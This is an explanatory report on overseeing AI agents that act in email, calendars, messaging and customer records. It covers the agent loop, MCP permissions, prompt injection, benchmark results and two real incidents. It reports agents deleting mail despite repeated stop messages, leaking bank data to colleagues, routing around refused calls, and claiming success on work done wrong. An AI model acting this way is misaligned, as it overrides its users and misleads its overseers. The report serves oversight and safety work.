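# Monitoring and oversight of AI agents that work across email, calendars, messaging and customer records

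## How an office agent turns one instruction into a chain of actions

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and chooses its own next action until it finishes a task. In office work, its tools are ordinary programs such as a mailbox, a calendar, a team messaging channel and a database of customer records. A worker types one instruction, and the agent carries it out through a chain of requests to those programs, known as tool calls. Monitoring and oversight let people, and the software they set up, watch the chain, stop it and work out afterwards what happened. They are needed because the agent acts inside real accounts. An error in an email it sends reaches the customer at once, unlike an error in a chatbot's answer, which does no harm until somebody uses it.

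*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes an older arrangement in which the model suggested a list of steps and the user carried them out one by one, opening the calendar, sending the email and updating the customer record. Granados complains that the extra coordination and checking used up the time saved. But because a person carried out every action, nobody had to design oversight. Agents carry out the steps themselves, so oversight has to come from somewhere else.

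### The loop

Companies that build coding agents have published the clearest accounts of how agents work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop inside OpenAI's Codex. A program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle in five steps, and GitHub's *The agent loop* describes a third product, in which the model receives every earlier call and result on each pass.

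Coding agents edit files and run tests. The loop they run can also be used for office work, since Anthropic offers it to developers for their own applications and lets them connect outside services as tools. Mistakes are harder to undo in office work, though. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has already read.

The model never accesses the mailbox directly. It writes a request for a tool call, which the harness runs or declines, so an oversight check can be applied before the call runs. However, no complete plan exists in advance. The user states a goal and the agent chooses specific operations as results come in, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within their permissions. Different routes to the same goal involve different data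 and have different effects, so permission for one does not necessarily cover another. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

### Tools and permissions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents find and call a program's tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and donated it a year later to a fund under the Linux Foundation. Under the current rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's software asks a program's MCP server for its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model picks one, the software sends the call with the inputs filled in, and the server returns a result or an error. Some errors help the model correct itself, such as a notice that a date is in the past. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main MCP software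 kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it lets each product's developers choose the form of interaction and does not require a confirmation prompt.

MCP carries the agent's request, but the agent also needs delegated access, which is permission for software to act in a user's account. Users usually grant it through OAuth, a standard for authorising an application without giving it a password. Under Microsoft's definition, an application with delegated access acts on behalf of a signed-in user and cannot access anything that the user couldn't. This access is split into separate permissions, and Microsoft's *Configure API permissions* distinguishes between reading a user's calendar, writing to it and sending mail as the user.

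A worker who lets an application send mail has normally allowed it to send any future email to any recipient, and may have done so months before an email goes wrong. Some workers never make this decision themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connection once for a whole organisation, so it is already in place when employees first log in.

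### The model's working text

The model works on a task from a single stretch of text, whose maximum length is called the context window. Every email thread the agent opens and every record it looks up makes this text longer. As the text nears the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this process, and advises them to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again with every request.

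Office workers are unlikely to do that. They type rules like "Show me everything before you send it" at the start of a conversation, which is the part that compaction summarises. A single short task will seldom fill the context window, but a long session or a few large attachments might. It can also be hard to find out what survived. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the shortened text includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation, and users cannot read it directly.

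The working text also mixes the user's instructions with whatever the agent has read. Prompt injection is text in an email, page or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. In a March post on tool labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious event description in a Google calendar. Under this rule of thumb, the risk of a mail search depends on which other tools the agent has.

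### One sales enquiry in eight calls

Suppose a sales representative tells an agent, "Answer this sales enquiry, arrange a call and record it." The enquiry is an email from a possible customer who asks about prices and wants to talk this week. The agent might take the steps below. The reversibility marks are a judgement about how such programs commonly behave.

| Step | Tool call | Program | Reading or writing | Reversible or irreversible |
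|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search mail | Mail | Reading | Reversible: changes nothing |
| 2 | Read thread | Mail | Reading | Reversible: changes nothing |
| 3 | Look up the customer record | Customer records | Reading | Reversible: changes nothing |
| 4 | Check calendar | Calendar | Reading | Reversible: changes nothing |
| 5 | Create event | Calendar | Writing | Reversible, apart from any invitation it emails |
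| 6 | Update record | Customer records | Writing | Reversible if the program keeps the old values |
| 7 | Post to the team channel | Messaging | Writing | Irreversible once a colleague has read it |
| 8 | Send reply | Mail | Writing | Irreversible |

The four reading steps change nothing, but they set up most of what can go wrong. Step 2 adds a stranger's words to the agent's working text, and step 3 adds confidential data. The trifecta is complete by step 8, when the agent can write to outsiders. If the agent picks the wrong company at step 3, that error passes into the record, the team post and perhaps the reply, and errors multiply as chains grow longer. The chain can also produce side effects, which are changes the task did not call for, such as an invitation to everyone who was ever copied into the thread.

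The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own labels for tools, which classify these calls differently. A server can mark a tool as read-only, or mark a tool that changes things as either destructive or merely additive. An unmarked tool counts as potentially destructive. Because sending a reply only adds a message, a developer following the MCP maintainers' advice would correctly label the send tool non-destructive. An agent program that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would then send the reply without asking, even though this is the least reversible of the eight steps. The program would catch this step if it based approvals on another label, which marks tools that reach outside a closed setting. All of these labels are only hints, since a dishonest server can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. The maintainers tell developers to rely on enforced controls for real guarantees.

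### Before, during and after

Oversight can act before an action, while the chain is running, or once it has finished.

Before an action, the harness can hold the call for review by a person or an automatic check. The person gets an approval prompt, while the automatic check uses a separate model or rule to allow or block the call without asking anyone. The kit that Anthropic documents supports both, with lists of allowed and forbidden tools, a prompt for the rest, and a mode in which a classifier model decides instead of the person. Under the July version of MCP, a tool can also return a request for confirmation instead of a result, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

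An approval prompt is of little use unless it shows what the agent is about to do. For an email, the representative needs to see the recipient and the full text, not just "Allow the agent to send email?" The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing a tool's inputs before the call. The representative also has to pay attention to the prompt. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests and to start approving them by reflex.

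Zhou and Zhang point out that approvals can also go stale, because conditions may change while an approved action is queued. For example, the representative might approve the reply at 10:00, and the customer might write at 10:05 that a colleague has taken over the purchase. Unless something checks again before the reply is sent, it still goes to the old contact. Refusing an action also blocks only that one call. The model receives the refusal as a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent refused permission to email the customer could put the same text in the calendar invitation.

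The person needs a reliable way to stop the chain while it runs, and it has to be built into the harness. If a typed "stop" is only added to the prompt, the model still has to interpret it, whereas the harness can refuse to run the next call. The kit that Anthropic describes lets a developer attach a hook, which is the developer's own code that runs before a tool call and can block it. A stop button could use such a hook to reject every further call once the person had pressed it. The kit can also cap the number of turns and the amount spent, but only if the developer sets those caps. With one call per turn, a cap of four turns would end the sales chain after the calendar check, before the agent had written anything. The turn cap is crude because it applies regardless of what the calls do. For long-running work, an optional MCP extension lets the agent's software cancel a task already under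 way, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's May notes on the release candidate.

Stopping the agent partway can cause problems. A halt after step 5 may leave the customer with an invitation and no explanation. If the agent has handed part of the job to a second agent, the second can carry on after the first has changed its plan, a problem Zhou and Zhang raise. The stop must therefore reach both agents. A person must also act quickly, since someone who notices the wrong company name at step 6 has only two calls left to intervene.

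A trace is the ordered record of the chain's inputs, tool calls, results and approvals. After the chain has run, the representative can use the trace to delete the event and restore the record, but can only follow up the reply with an apology by email. The harness has to store the trace outside the model's working text, because compaction replaces the older part of that text. Developers using Anthropic's kit can have it archive the full transcript just before each compaction.

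### Four programs, four logs

Most firms will begin with audit logs rather than a trace. An audit log is one program's record of who did what in it and when. The sales enquiry touches four programs, so its history is split across four logs. If each program records such events, steps 1, 2 and 8 are in the mail log, steps 3 and 6 in the customer database log, steps 4 and 5 in the calendar log, and step 7 in the messaging log.

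If the agent confuses two companies with similar names at step 3, the database still shows a valid edit to a real record, the calendar shows an ordinary meeting, and the mail log shows an ordinary reply to someone who had written in. The agent has edited one company's record and replied to another company, but no single log contains both facts. None of the logs contains the representative's instruction either, so a reader cannot tell from any one of them what the agent was supposed to do.

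Under delegated access, the agent's actions are logged under the representative's user name, so joining the four logs by user name and time would not reliably show which of them acted. South reports that systems often log an agent's call in a way that makes it indistinguishable from the user's own action. *AI Identity* (2026) partly attributes this to unmodified OAuth, which pushes agents to either replay the user's credentials or hold keys that grant too much access.

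If the representative was answering other mail in the same minute, the timestamps do not separate their work from the agent's. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also removed sessions, which could have linked calls to the same server, so each request is now independent (*Key Changes*, 2026).

The same revision provides a better link by standardising the names used to pass a trace identifier along with each tool call. According to the Model Context Protocol notes, monitoring software can then follow a call from the agent's program through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next, and show it all as one tree. South proposes credentials that name both the person and the agent, so that a log entry records who authorised an action and which agent performed it. Both remedies work only as far as the programs along the chain support them. If the calendar drops the identifier,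 steps 4 and 5 will be missing from the tree, and whoever investigates the sales enquiry will have to compare timestamps again.

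## Tests of agents in simulated offices

A simulated office is a set of small databases that stand in for a company's mailbox, calendar and customer records. Researchers connect an agent to them, give it a task such as cancelling a meeting, and compare the resulting databases with the state a correct run would have left. No real customer receives an email, so researchers can let the agent make mistakes and count them. They can also restore the databases and give another model the same task.

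### Checking the final state

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind. Its simulated office has five domains: a calendar with 300 events, a mailbox with 500 emails, records of 500 website visits, a list of 200 customers and a board of 300 project tasks. The agent works on them through 26 tools. The researchers wrote 69 task templates and filled each with different names and dates to make ten tasks, or 690 in all. Each template has a function that works out the correct final state of the office. For "Cancel my next meeting with Nadia", that state is the original data with only that meeting deleted.

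When the agent stops, a program compares all five databases with the correct state. The agent passes if they match. If they don't match and the agent has changed something, the failure also counts as a side effect. The steps the agent took don't affect the result. One agent tried to add a task to a board it called "Front End", got an error because the board's name was "Front end", corrected the call and passed. A test that compared the agent's calls with a model answer could have failed it for the extra call.

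In the Nadia task, an agent running on GPT-4 deleted the wrong event. An agent that makes this mistake can still report that it cancelled the meeting, and someone who reads only the report has no reason to doubt it. The comparison exposes the error because Nadia's meeting is still in the calendar and another is missing. In another task, the agent had to forward emails to a colleague called Fatima and made up an address for her instead of looking it up.

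A state check does not cover what the agent tells the user. WorkBench leaves out tasks that only ask for information, because neither a right nor a wrong answer changes the databases. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a test from the software company Postman that uses long chains of requests to simulated web services, checks both the state and the answer. After the researchers set aside some suspect tasks, 77% of the failures on the longest chains had the right final state but a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of those failures came from two of the nine simulated environments, so the share may not hold for other tasks, but the result shows that an agent can do the work correctly and misreport it.

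### WorkBench scores in 2024 and 2026

In the first results, from 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks and the weakest model, Llama2-70B, completed at most 3%. GPT-4 did best on calendar tasks (65%) and worst on customer records (23%). It completed 36% of the tasks that needed at least one change and 18% of those that needed two or more.

The scoring rule slightly raised the scores of weak agents, because an agent that does nothing passes any task where the correct outcome is no change. This is true of 122 of the 690 tasks, such as when a user asks the agent to cancel the meetings on a day that has none. The model Mixtral-8x7B passed 77% of these tasks and 2% of the rest.

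Two of the original researchers repeated the test with 24 models in June 2026. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks and left side effects in 1.9%, whereas GPT-4 left side effects in 26% in 2024. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% and left side effects in 3.9%. Cheaper models still did much worse. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, completed 58.8% and left side effects in 30.3%.

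Some of the rise came from changes to the test. The researchers corrected faulty answer keys and ambiguous wording, and GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one. They also stopped extracting tool calls from the model's prose, a method that had caused many of the 2024 failures. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and Styles and Miller have no reliable way to separate memorization from skill.

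Their figures do not support their conclusion that the strongest agents now "fail almost entirely in harmless ways". Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks and left side effects in about 13 of them. Fewer than half of GPT-4's failures in 2024 involved a side effect. Failures have become much rarer, but when one of the best agents fails, it has usually changed something. Some of these changes matter more than others, because WorkBench counts both a chart drawn over the wrong dates and an email to the wrong person as side effects.

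The remaining mistakes could plausibly happen in a real office. In one test, a user suspected that Dmitri had overdue tasks and asked the agent to book a meeting with him if he did. Dmitri had two tasks due that day and none overdue, but the agent booked the meeting. Other agents did not account for the limit of five results per search and treated the first five calendar events as the complete list.

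### EmailBench

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a newer test that Microsoft researchers published in September 2026, has 206 tasks in 16 categories, from creating mail filters to preparing for meetings. The researchers chose topics partly from counts of people's requests to a prototype email agent. The mailbox holds 65 invented messages, modelled on the public email archive of the energy company Enron, and 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. The agent has 46 tools and at most 15 rounds of the loop to finish a task.

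Grading has two parts. Fixed checks look for particular conditions in the final state or the answer, such as whether a folder exists. A language model then reads the request, the answer and a shortened list of the tool calls, and scores them against written criteria. If a task has both, each contributes half of the score. To pass, the agent must score at least 0.5 and meet every condition marked critical.

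The researchers ran eight configurations once each in early May 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 33.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 (29.6%), GPT-5.4 with reasoning (28.2%), GPT-5.5 with reasoning (27.7%), GPT-5.4 (25.7%), GPT-5.2 (22.8%), o3 (22.3%) and GPT-5 (20.9%). They did not test Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.8, the two best models on WorkBench, so 33.5% is not the limit for current agents.

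| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lowest and highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folders | 9 | 89% | 44–89% |
| Mail filters | 10 | 80% | 20–90% |
| Settings | 8 | 75% | 50–75% |
| Writing or changing messages | 15 | 73% | 47–73% |
| Inbox clean-up | 9 | 44% | 11–56% |
| Calendar triage | 8 | 38% | 25–38% |
| Reading messages | 39 | 36% | 23–38% |
| To-do lists | 9 | 22% | 0–22% |
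| Meeting preparation | 9 | 22% | 0–22% |
| Orchestration (workflows with several steps) | 17 | 18% | 12–18% |
| Changing the calendar | 12 | 17% | 8–25% |
| Contacts | 12 | 17% | 8–25% |
| Workflows across programs | 12 | 17% | 0–17% |
| Reading the calendar | 12 | 8% | 8–25% |
| Analysis across programs | 15 | 7% | 7–27% |
| Project boards | 10 | 0% | 0–20% |

The agents did well on self-contained changes and badly on work that combined several kinds of data. Sonnet passed 38% of tasks involving one domain, such as messages or the calendar, and 17% of tasks involving three. Many categories contain about ten tasks, so one task can change a category's score by about ten percentage points.

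Sonnet failed two tasks in three, but broken tool calls explain very little of this, since 99.7% of its 1,170 calls ran without an error. Such a call can still fetch the wrong messages or finish only part of the job, so a dashboard that counts successful calls would have missed most of these failures.

Singh and colleagues did not label the causes of failure, so the causes cannot be ranked, but their records show two broad patterns. Sonnet usually attempted the tasks it failed, making tool calls in 130 of 137. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 tasks without making any tool calls. Four of the configurations all failed the same 117 tasks, and calendar work made up 45% of that group, compared with 35% of the whole test.

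In one failed run, Sonnet was asked to sort an inbox into three folders in a set order. It created the folders and moved some messages, then listed the inbox again, created the same three folders again and ran out of rounds after 29 calls. It ended with a statement that it would continue fetching messages. The run passed all six fixed checks, which covered the folders' names and some of the moves but not whether the job was complete. It failed only on the written criteria, which a model judged. EmailBench's fixed checks are narrower than WorkBench's comparison of every database, and they can also miss unwanted changes that nobody thought to check for.

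The simulated office may have contributed to that failure, because its message lists never update. An agent that moves an email and looks again still finds it in the inbox. EmailBench also lacked tools for project boards, 30 of its tasks named a user whose mailbox did not exist, and a rounding error gave four calendar events a length of zero. When the researchers removed the 54 tasks affected by the first two faults, Sonnet's score fell to 28.3%, so those faults do not account for the low scores. The calendar errors remained and make the calendar results hard to trust.

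GPT-5.5 passed 95% of WorkBench tasks, and a configuration labelled GPT-5.5 with reasoning passed 28% of EmailBench tasks. Harder tasks, different grading and the faults in EmailBench could all contribute to the gap, but no published result shows how much each one matters. A buyer who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge the agent.

### Running the same task ten times

EmailBench ran each task once per configuration, so its results cannot show whether an agent would behave the same way if given the same task again. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 19 tasks and ran every combination ten times, for 1,140 traces. The tasks covered finding information, scheduling, calculation, work with several tools, and deliberately vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."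 The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

Yagubyan measured repetition in three ways. The first compares the order of tools in two runs. It counts how many tools one would have to add, remove or swap to turn one list into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1 to give a similarity score. If one run searches mail, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The second compares the inputs to the calls at each step, dividing the number of inputs found in both runs by the number found in either. The third checks whether the final answers match word for word.

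The order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87. Inputs were less similar (0.69), and fewer than 5% of final answers matched exactly. Inputs were less consistent for vague requests (0.52) than for clear ones (0.72). Sixty percent of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests a monitor could compare an agent's first two calls with a reference run and flag any departure.

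The case for such a monitor is that agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the order of tools was most consistent, compared with 61.2% where it was less consistent. Consistency of inputs did not predict success, and Yagubyan calls variation in inputs benign. That conclusion goes too far for office work, because many differences in inputs, such as a rephrased search, are harmless, but a changed recipient is not. The agent that cancelled the wrong meeting in WorkBench chose the right tool but gave it the wrong event, and a monitor that compared only the order of tools would have allowed the call.

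Repeated tests also show that models with similar best results can differ widely in consistency. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once ranged only from 85% to 92%, while the share it passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The second figure is more useful for office work, because a second attempt does not undo an email sent during the first.

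### How errors multiply along a chain

A small error rate at each step can add up to a large one over a chain of steps. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before it, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p* to the power *n*.

| Success at each step | 8 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 1% |
| 98% | 85% | 67% | 13% |
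| 99% | 92% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would therefore complete an eight-call chain like the sales enquiry about 85% of the time, and a 20-step chain about two-thirds of the time.

Wan and colleagues tested this rule by measuring how often models passed each subtask alone, multiplying the rates, and comparing the result with the models' pass rate on chains of 20 subtasks. The rule predicted a pass rate of 41%, but the models achieved 74%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate subtask in a chain. The models still did worse on the chains than on single subtasks, of which they passed 93%.

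One reason is that agents repair some of their errors. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, its effective success rate at each step rises from *p* to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). An agent that gets 98% of steps right and repairs half its errors has an effective rate of 99%, which raises its success rate over 20 steps from 67% to 82%.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents repair their own errors. They examined 1,259 traces of agents that worked through websites and desktop programs, mostly by clicking and typing on the screen, and found 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 55% of the errors in desktop tasks and 33% of those in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. They finished 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 21% of those in which they repaired none, and 18% of those in which they repaired only some, so repairing only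 some errors seems to help little. Task difficulty may explain part of this pattern, since errors in easier tasks are probably also easier to repair.

Given these results, a supervisor who stepped in at every error would make many unnecessary interruptions. Duan and colleagues built a program that predicts which errors an agent will leave unrepaired, and it caught between 59% and 75% of them, depending on the model. But waiting for an agent to repair its own error is safe only while the agent can still undo what it has done. If it picks the wrong recipient and sends the email in the next call, it can't repair the error two steps later.

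The other reason is that errors are correlated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this can push the success rate above or below the simple prediction. In an extreme case, an agent might misunderstand 2% of its tasks and get every step of those wrong, while making no errors in the rest. It would get 98% of its steps right and complete 98% of its tasks, however long they were.

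Within a single run, correlation means that one error makes another more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measures this with a "stickiness ratio", the chance of an error straight after another error divided by the chance after a correct step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports errors in 8.9% of steps after an error and 3.1% after a correct step, which gives a ratio of 2.87. Those steps were parts of models' written reasoning, not calls to office programs. Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a result in which a coding agent's file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If office agents behave the same way, a supervisor who finds one error in a trace should check the steps after it especially carefully.

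### What a supervisor cannot learn from a score

All these tests depend on someone knowing the right outcome, or at least the conditions for it, in advance. WorkBench can detect that an agent deleted the wrong meeting because a function has already worked out which one should be deleted. When an agent in a live office deletes a meeting and reports success, the supervisor has no correct answer to compare against and must work out from the instruction and the trace whether it was the right meeting.

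A score is also an average over tasks that somebody else chose. Claude Fable 5 left side effects in 1.9% of its WorkBench tasks. At that rate, a team that gave an agent 200 tasks a week could expect side effects in about four of them. The score would not help the team find those four, or tell whether the agent had misdrawn a chart or emailed the wrong customer. The real rate could well be higher. Styles and Miller regard their scores as optimistic because real inboxes hold thousands of old messages and spam, and real calendars hold years of events.

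The tests also don't include a supervisor. In both WorkBench and EmailBench, the agent receives one request and works until it finishes or runs out of steps, and nobody answers its questions, refuses a tool call or stops it. Singh and colleagues warn against using their results to certify agents for unsupervised work, and want future tests to check whether an agent respects safeguards such as confirmation before consequential actions. Until tests do that, even a very high score gives no evidence that the agent will wait for approval or stop when told to.

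## Two accidents: a deleted inbox and a report sent to the wrong channel

Nobody in the simulated offices tried to stop the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried to stop an agent that was deleting her real email. In October the investor Shane Mac described an agent that had posted his bank balances to his colleagues. Both accounts rest mainly on the owners' posts and screenshots, which show what the owners saw but not everything the software did.

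### Yue's inbox

Yue used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Hers ran on a Mac mini desktop, and she messaged it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts when she added her real inbox. She told it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and not to act until she said so.

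The real inbox was far larger. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explains that its size triggered compaction, which shortens the agent's working text, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete mail in bulk. One command, labelled a "nuclear option" in a comment, was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and ended every process on it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

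Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) puts the number at more than 200, Windows Central at "hundreds", and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* at thousands. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. It seems unlikely that the agent deleted the whole inbox, because the visible command spared recent mail and Yue interrupted the run. Some of the mail may have been recoverable, since Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

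The cause is uncertain too. Yue attributed the accident to compaction, but confirming that would take a trace. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, suggests the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the toy inbox. It may also have extended the archiving job it was already doing. Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

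Under any of these explanations, the only thing preventing the agent from deleting her mail was a one-sentence instruction in the model's working text. The weeks of success on the toy inbox were weak evidence that the agent would keep following that instruction, because the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote a "hard rule" into its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. A rule stored in memory is more likely to survive compaction, but it works only if the model follows it.

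### Why the stop messages failed

An X user told Yue that sending only the word "stop" would have aborted the run. PC Gamer found it strange that she had never done so, and raised the possibility that the incident was not real. A more ordinary explanation is that, before a change made just after the incident, OpenClaw recognised a stop command only when it was the whole message. The accepted commands were "/stop" and six plain words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The software would therefore have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation.

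The change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", two of the phrases Yue had typed, and made the software ignore trailing punctuation. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also list "do not do that" and stop words in other languages. The whole message must still match a listed phrase, presumably so that a message like "Stop sending me the weekly summary" doesn't abort an unrelated job. Someone who types a phrase missing from the list, such as "You're deleting the wrong emails", therefore still has to rely on the model to read the message and act on it.

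An ordinary message that arrives during a run goes into a queue, so the model may not read it for some time. The queue's setting determines when the model receives it. According to the OpenClaw Playbook, a guide from May 2026, the default at the time was to collect new messages and deliver them after the run ended. If Yue's agent had that setting in February, her messages would have waited until it had finished deleting. Another setting, described in OpenClaw's documentation from around the same time, delivered messages sooner, but only after the agent had completed all the tool calls it had just requested.

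The current default is faster. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, when the model has requested several calls to run one after another, the software checks for new messages between them and can skip calls that have not started. But it lets a running call finish, and if the calls run in parallel, it skips none of them. The model then receives the message and decides what to do next. The documentation warns that a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". Exact stop commands bypass this queue and report whether the cancellation worked. Replit, which makes a coding agent, also has a queue for typed messages and a separate Stop button.

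A single call can also do a lot of damage. Another comment in Yue's screenshot reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop ran inside one command, the software would have counted the whole loop as one tool call, and a message held until the call ended would not have gone through until the old mail was gone.

### The arithmetic of delay

While an agent works at a steady pace, the damage grows in proportion to the delay:

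actions completed = rate × time until the stop takes effect

If each call affects several emails, the number of emails affected per minute is the number of calls per minute multiplied by the number of emails per call. The table below uses invented numbers for an agent that makes six calls a minute. Twenty emails per call matches the limit in one search command in Yue's screenshot. Three minutes is the time between her first and last messages there, but her agent's actual rate is unknown.

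| Emails deleted per call | Stop takes effect after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 20 | 20 | 120 | 360 |
| 100 | 100 | 600 | 1,800 |

The time it takes to stop an agent includes noticing the problem, sending the stop command, and waiting for it to take effect. Suppose an agent deletes 120 emails a minute. Its owner takes 60 seconds to notice and 15 seconds to type a stop message, which then waits 45 seconds in a queue. The agent deletes 240 emails in those two minutes. If the stop command worked instantly, the agent would delete 150. It would still delete 120 of those before the owner noticed, and a faster stop command can't prevent that.

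If a cap on deletions makes the software pause for approval after every 20 emails, the owner loses at most 20, however long she takes to notice. The cap has to count emails rather than tool calls, because one call can delete emails in bulk.

### Typed requests, ended processes and revoked access

Yue's typed requests could work only if the software running the deletions followed them. Ending the processes on the Mac mini did not require the agent's cooperation. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox would not have required it either, because the mail provider would have refused the agent's next request.

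| Way to stop | What it depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request in ordinary language | The message reaches the model and the model obeys | The running call finishes and more may follow |
| Exact stop command | The agent's software recognises the command | The owner forgets the wording or adds to it |
| Ending the process | Someone can reach the computer or its controls | The agent keeps its permissions and can resume if restarted |
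| Revoking access | The mail provider enforces the change | The agent can keep working in other programs |

Neither of the last two methods restores deleted mail, and a mail provider may still complete a request it has already accepted. Revoking access can also take time to work, because some services keep accepting an access token, the temporary key that an application sends with each request, until it expires.

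If Yue's agent reached her mail through OAuth, she could probably have revoked its access from her phone. Few people would think of that while watching their email disappear, and finding the right settings page takes time. Closing the chat app would not have reliably stopped the agent. OpenClaw's *Command queue* says that a run can continue after the user's app disconnects, although the software checks before each later action whether the user still has authority.

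If an agent runs in a company's cloud, its owner can't go to the computer and stop it there. The owner needs a stop control from the company that hosts the agent, or has to revoke the agent's access in each connected program.

### Mac's bank balances

Shane Mac used Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXSI. On 1 October 2026 it posted a "monthly financial audit" of his personal accounts to his company's Slack channel for executives. The post appeared under Mac's name. It included his bank balances, his card payments and the cost of septic tank drains for a home gym in a barn, according to *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026). When Mac complained, the bot replied that it was checking the "Exec Team" channel and would delete the post if it was still there.

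InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a brief second-hand report in Ukrainian, attributes the leak to a mix-up of chat names. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links it to Grok Bot's agents sharing one cloud computer. Both explanations could be true. An agent could have reached both the bank data and the company's Slack through shared files and connections, then chosen the wrong channel because it confused the names.

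On 30 September, the day before the leak, Musk promoted a new feature that lets Grok Bot search and manage a user's finances, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026). It works through Plaid, a service that links applications to bank accounts. It isn't clear whether Mac used the feature.

By the time Mac objected, the audit was already in the channel. Even if he had been watching, he would have had little chance to stop it, because posting a message takes a single call.

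Meta had a similar accident in March 2026. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer publicly on a company forum instead of showing it only to the engineer. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* adds that the answer was wrong, and that an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data for a short time.

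### Which safeguards would have worked

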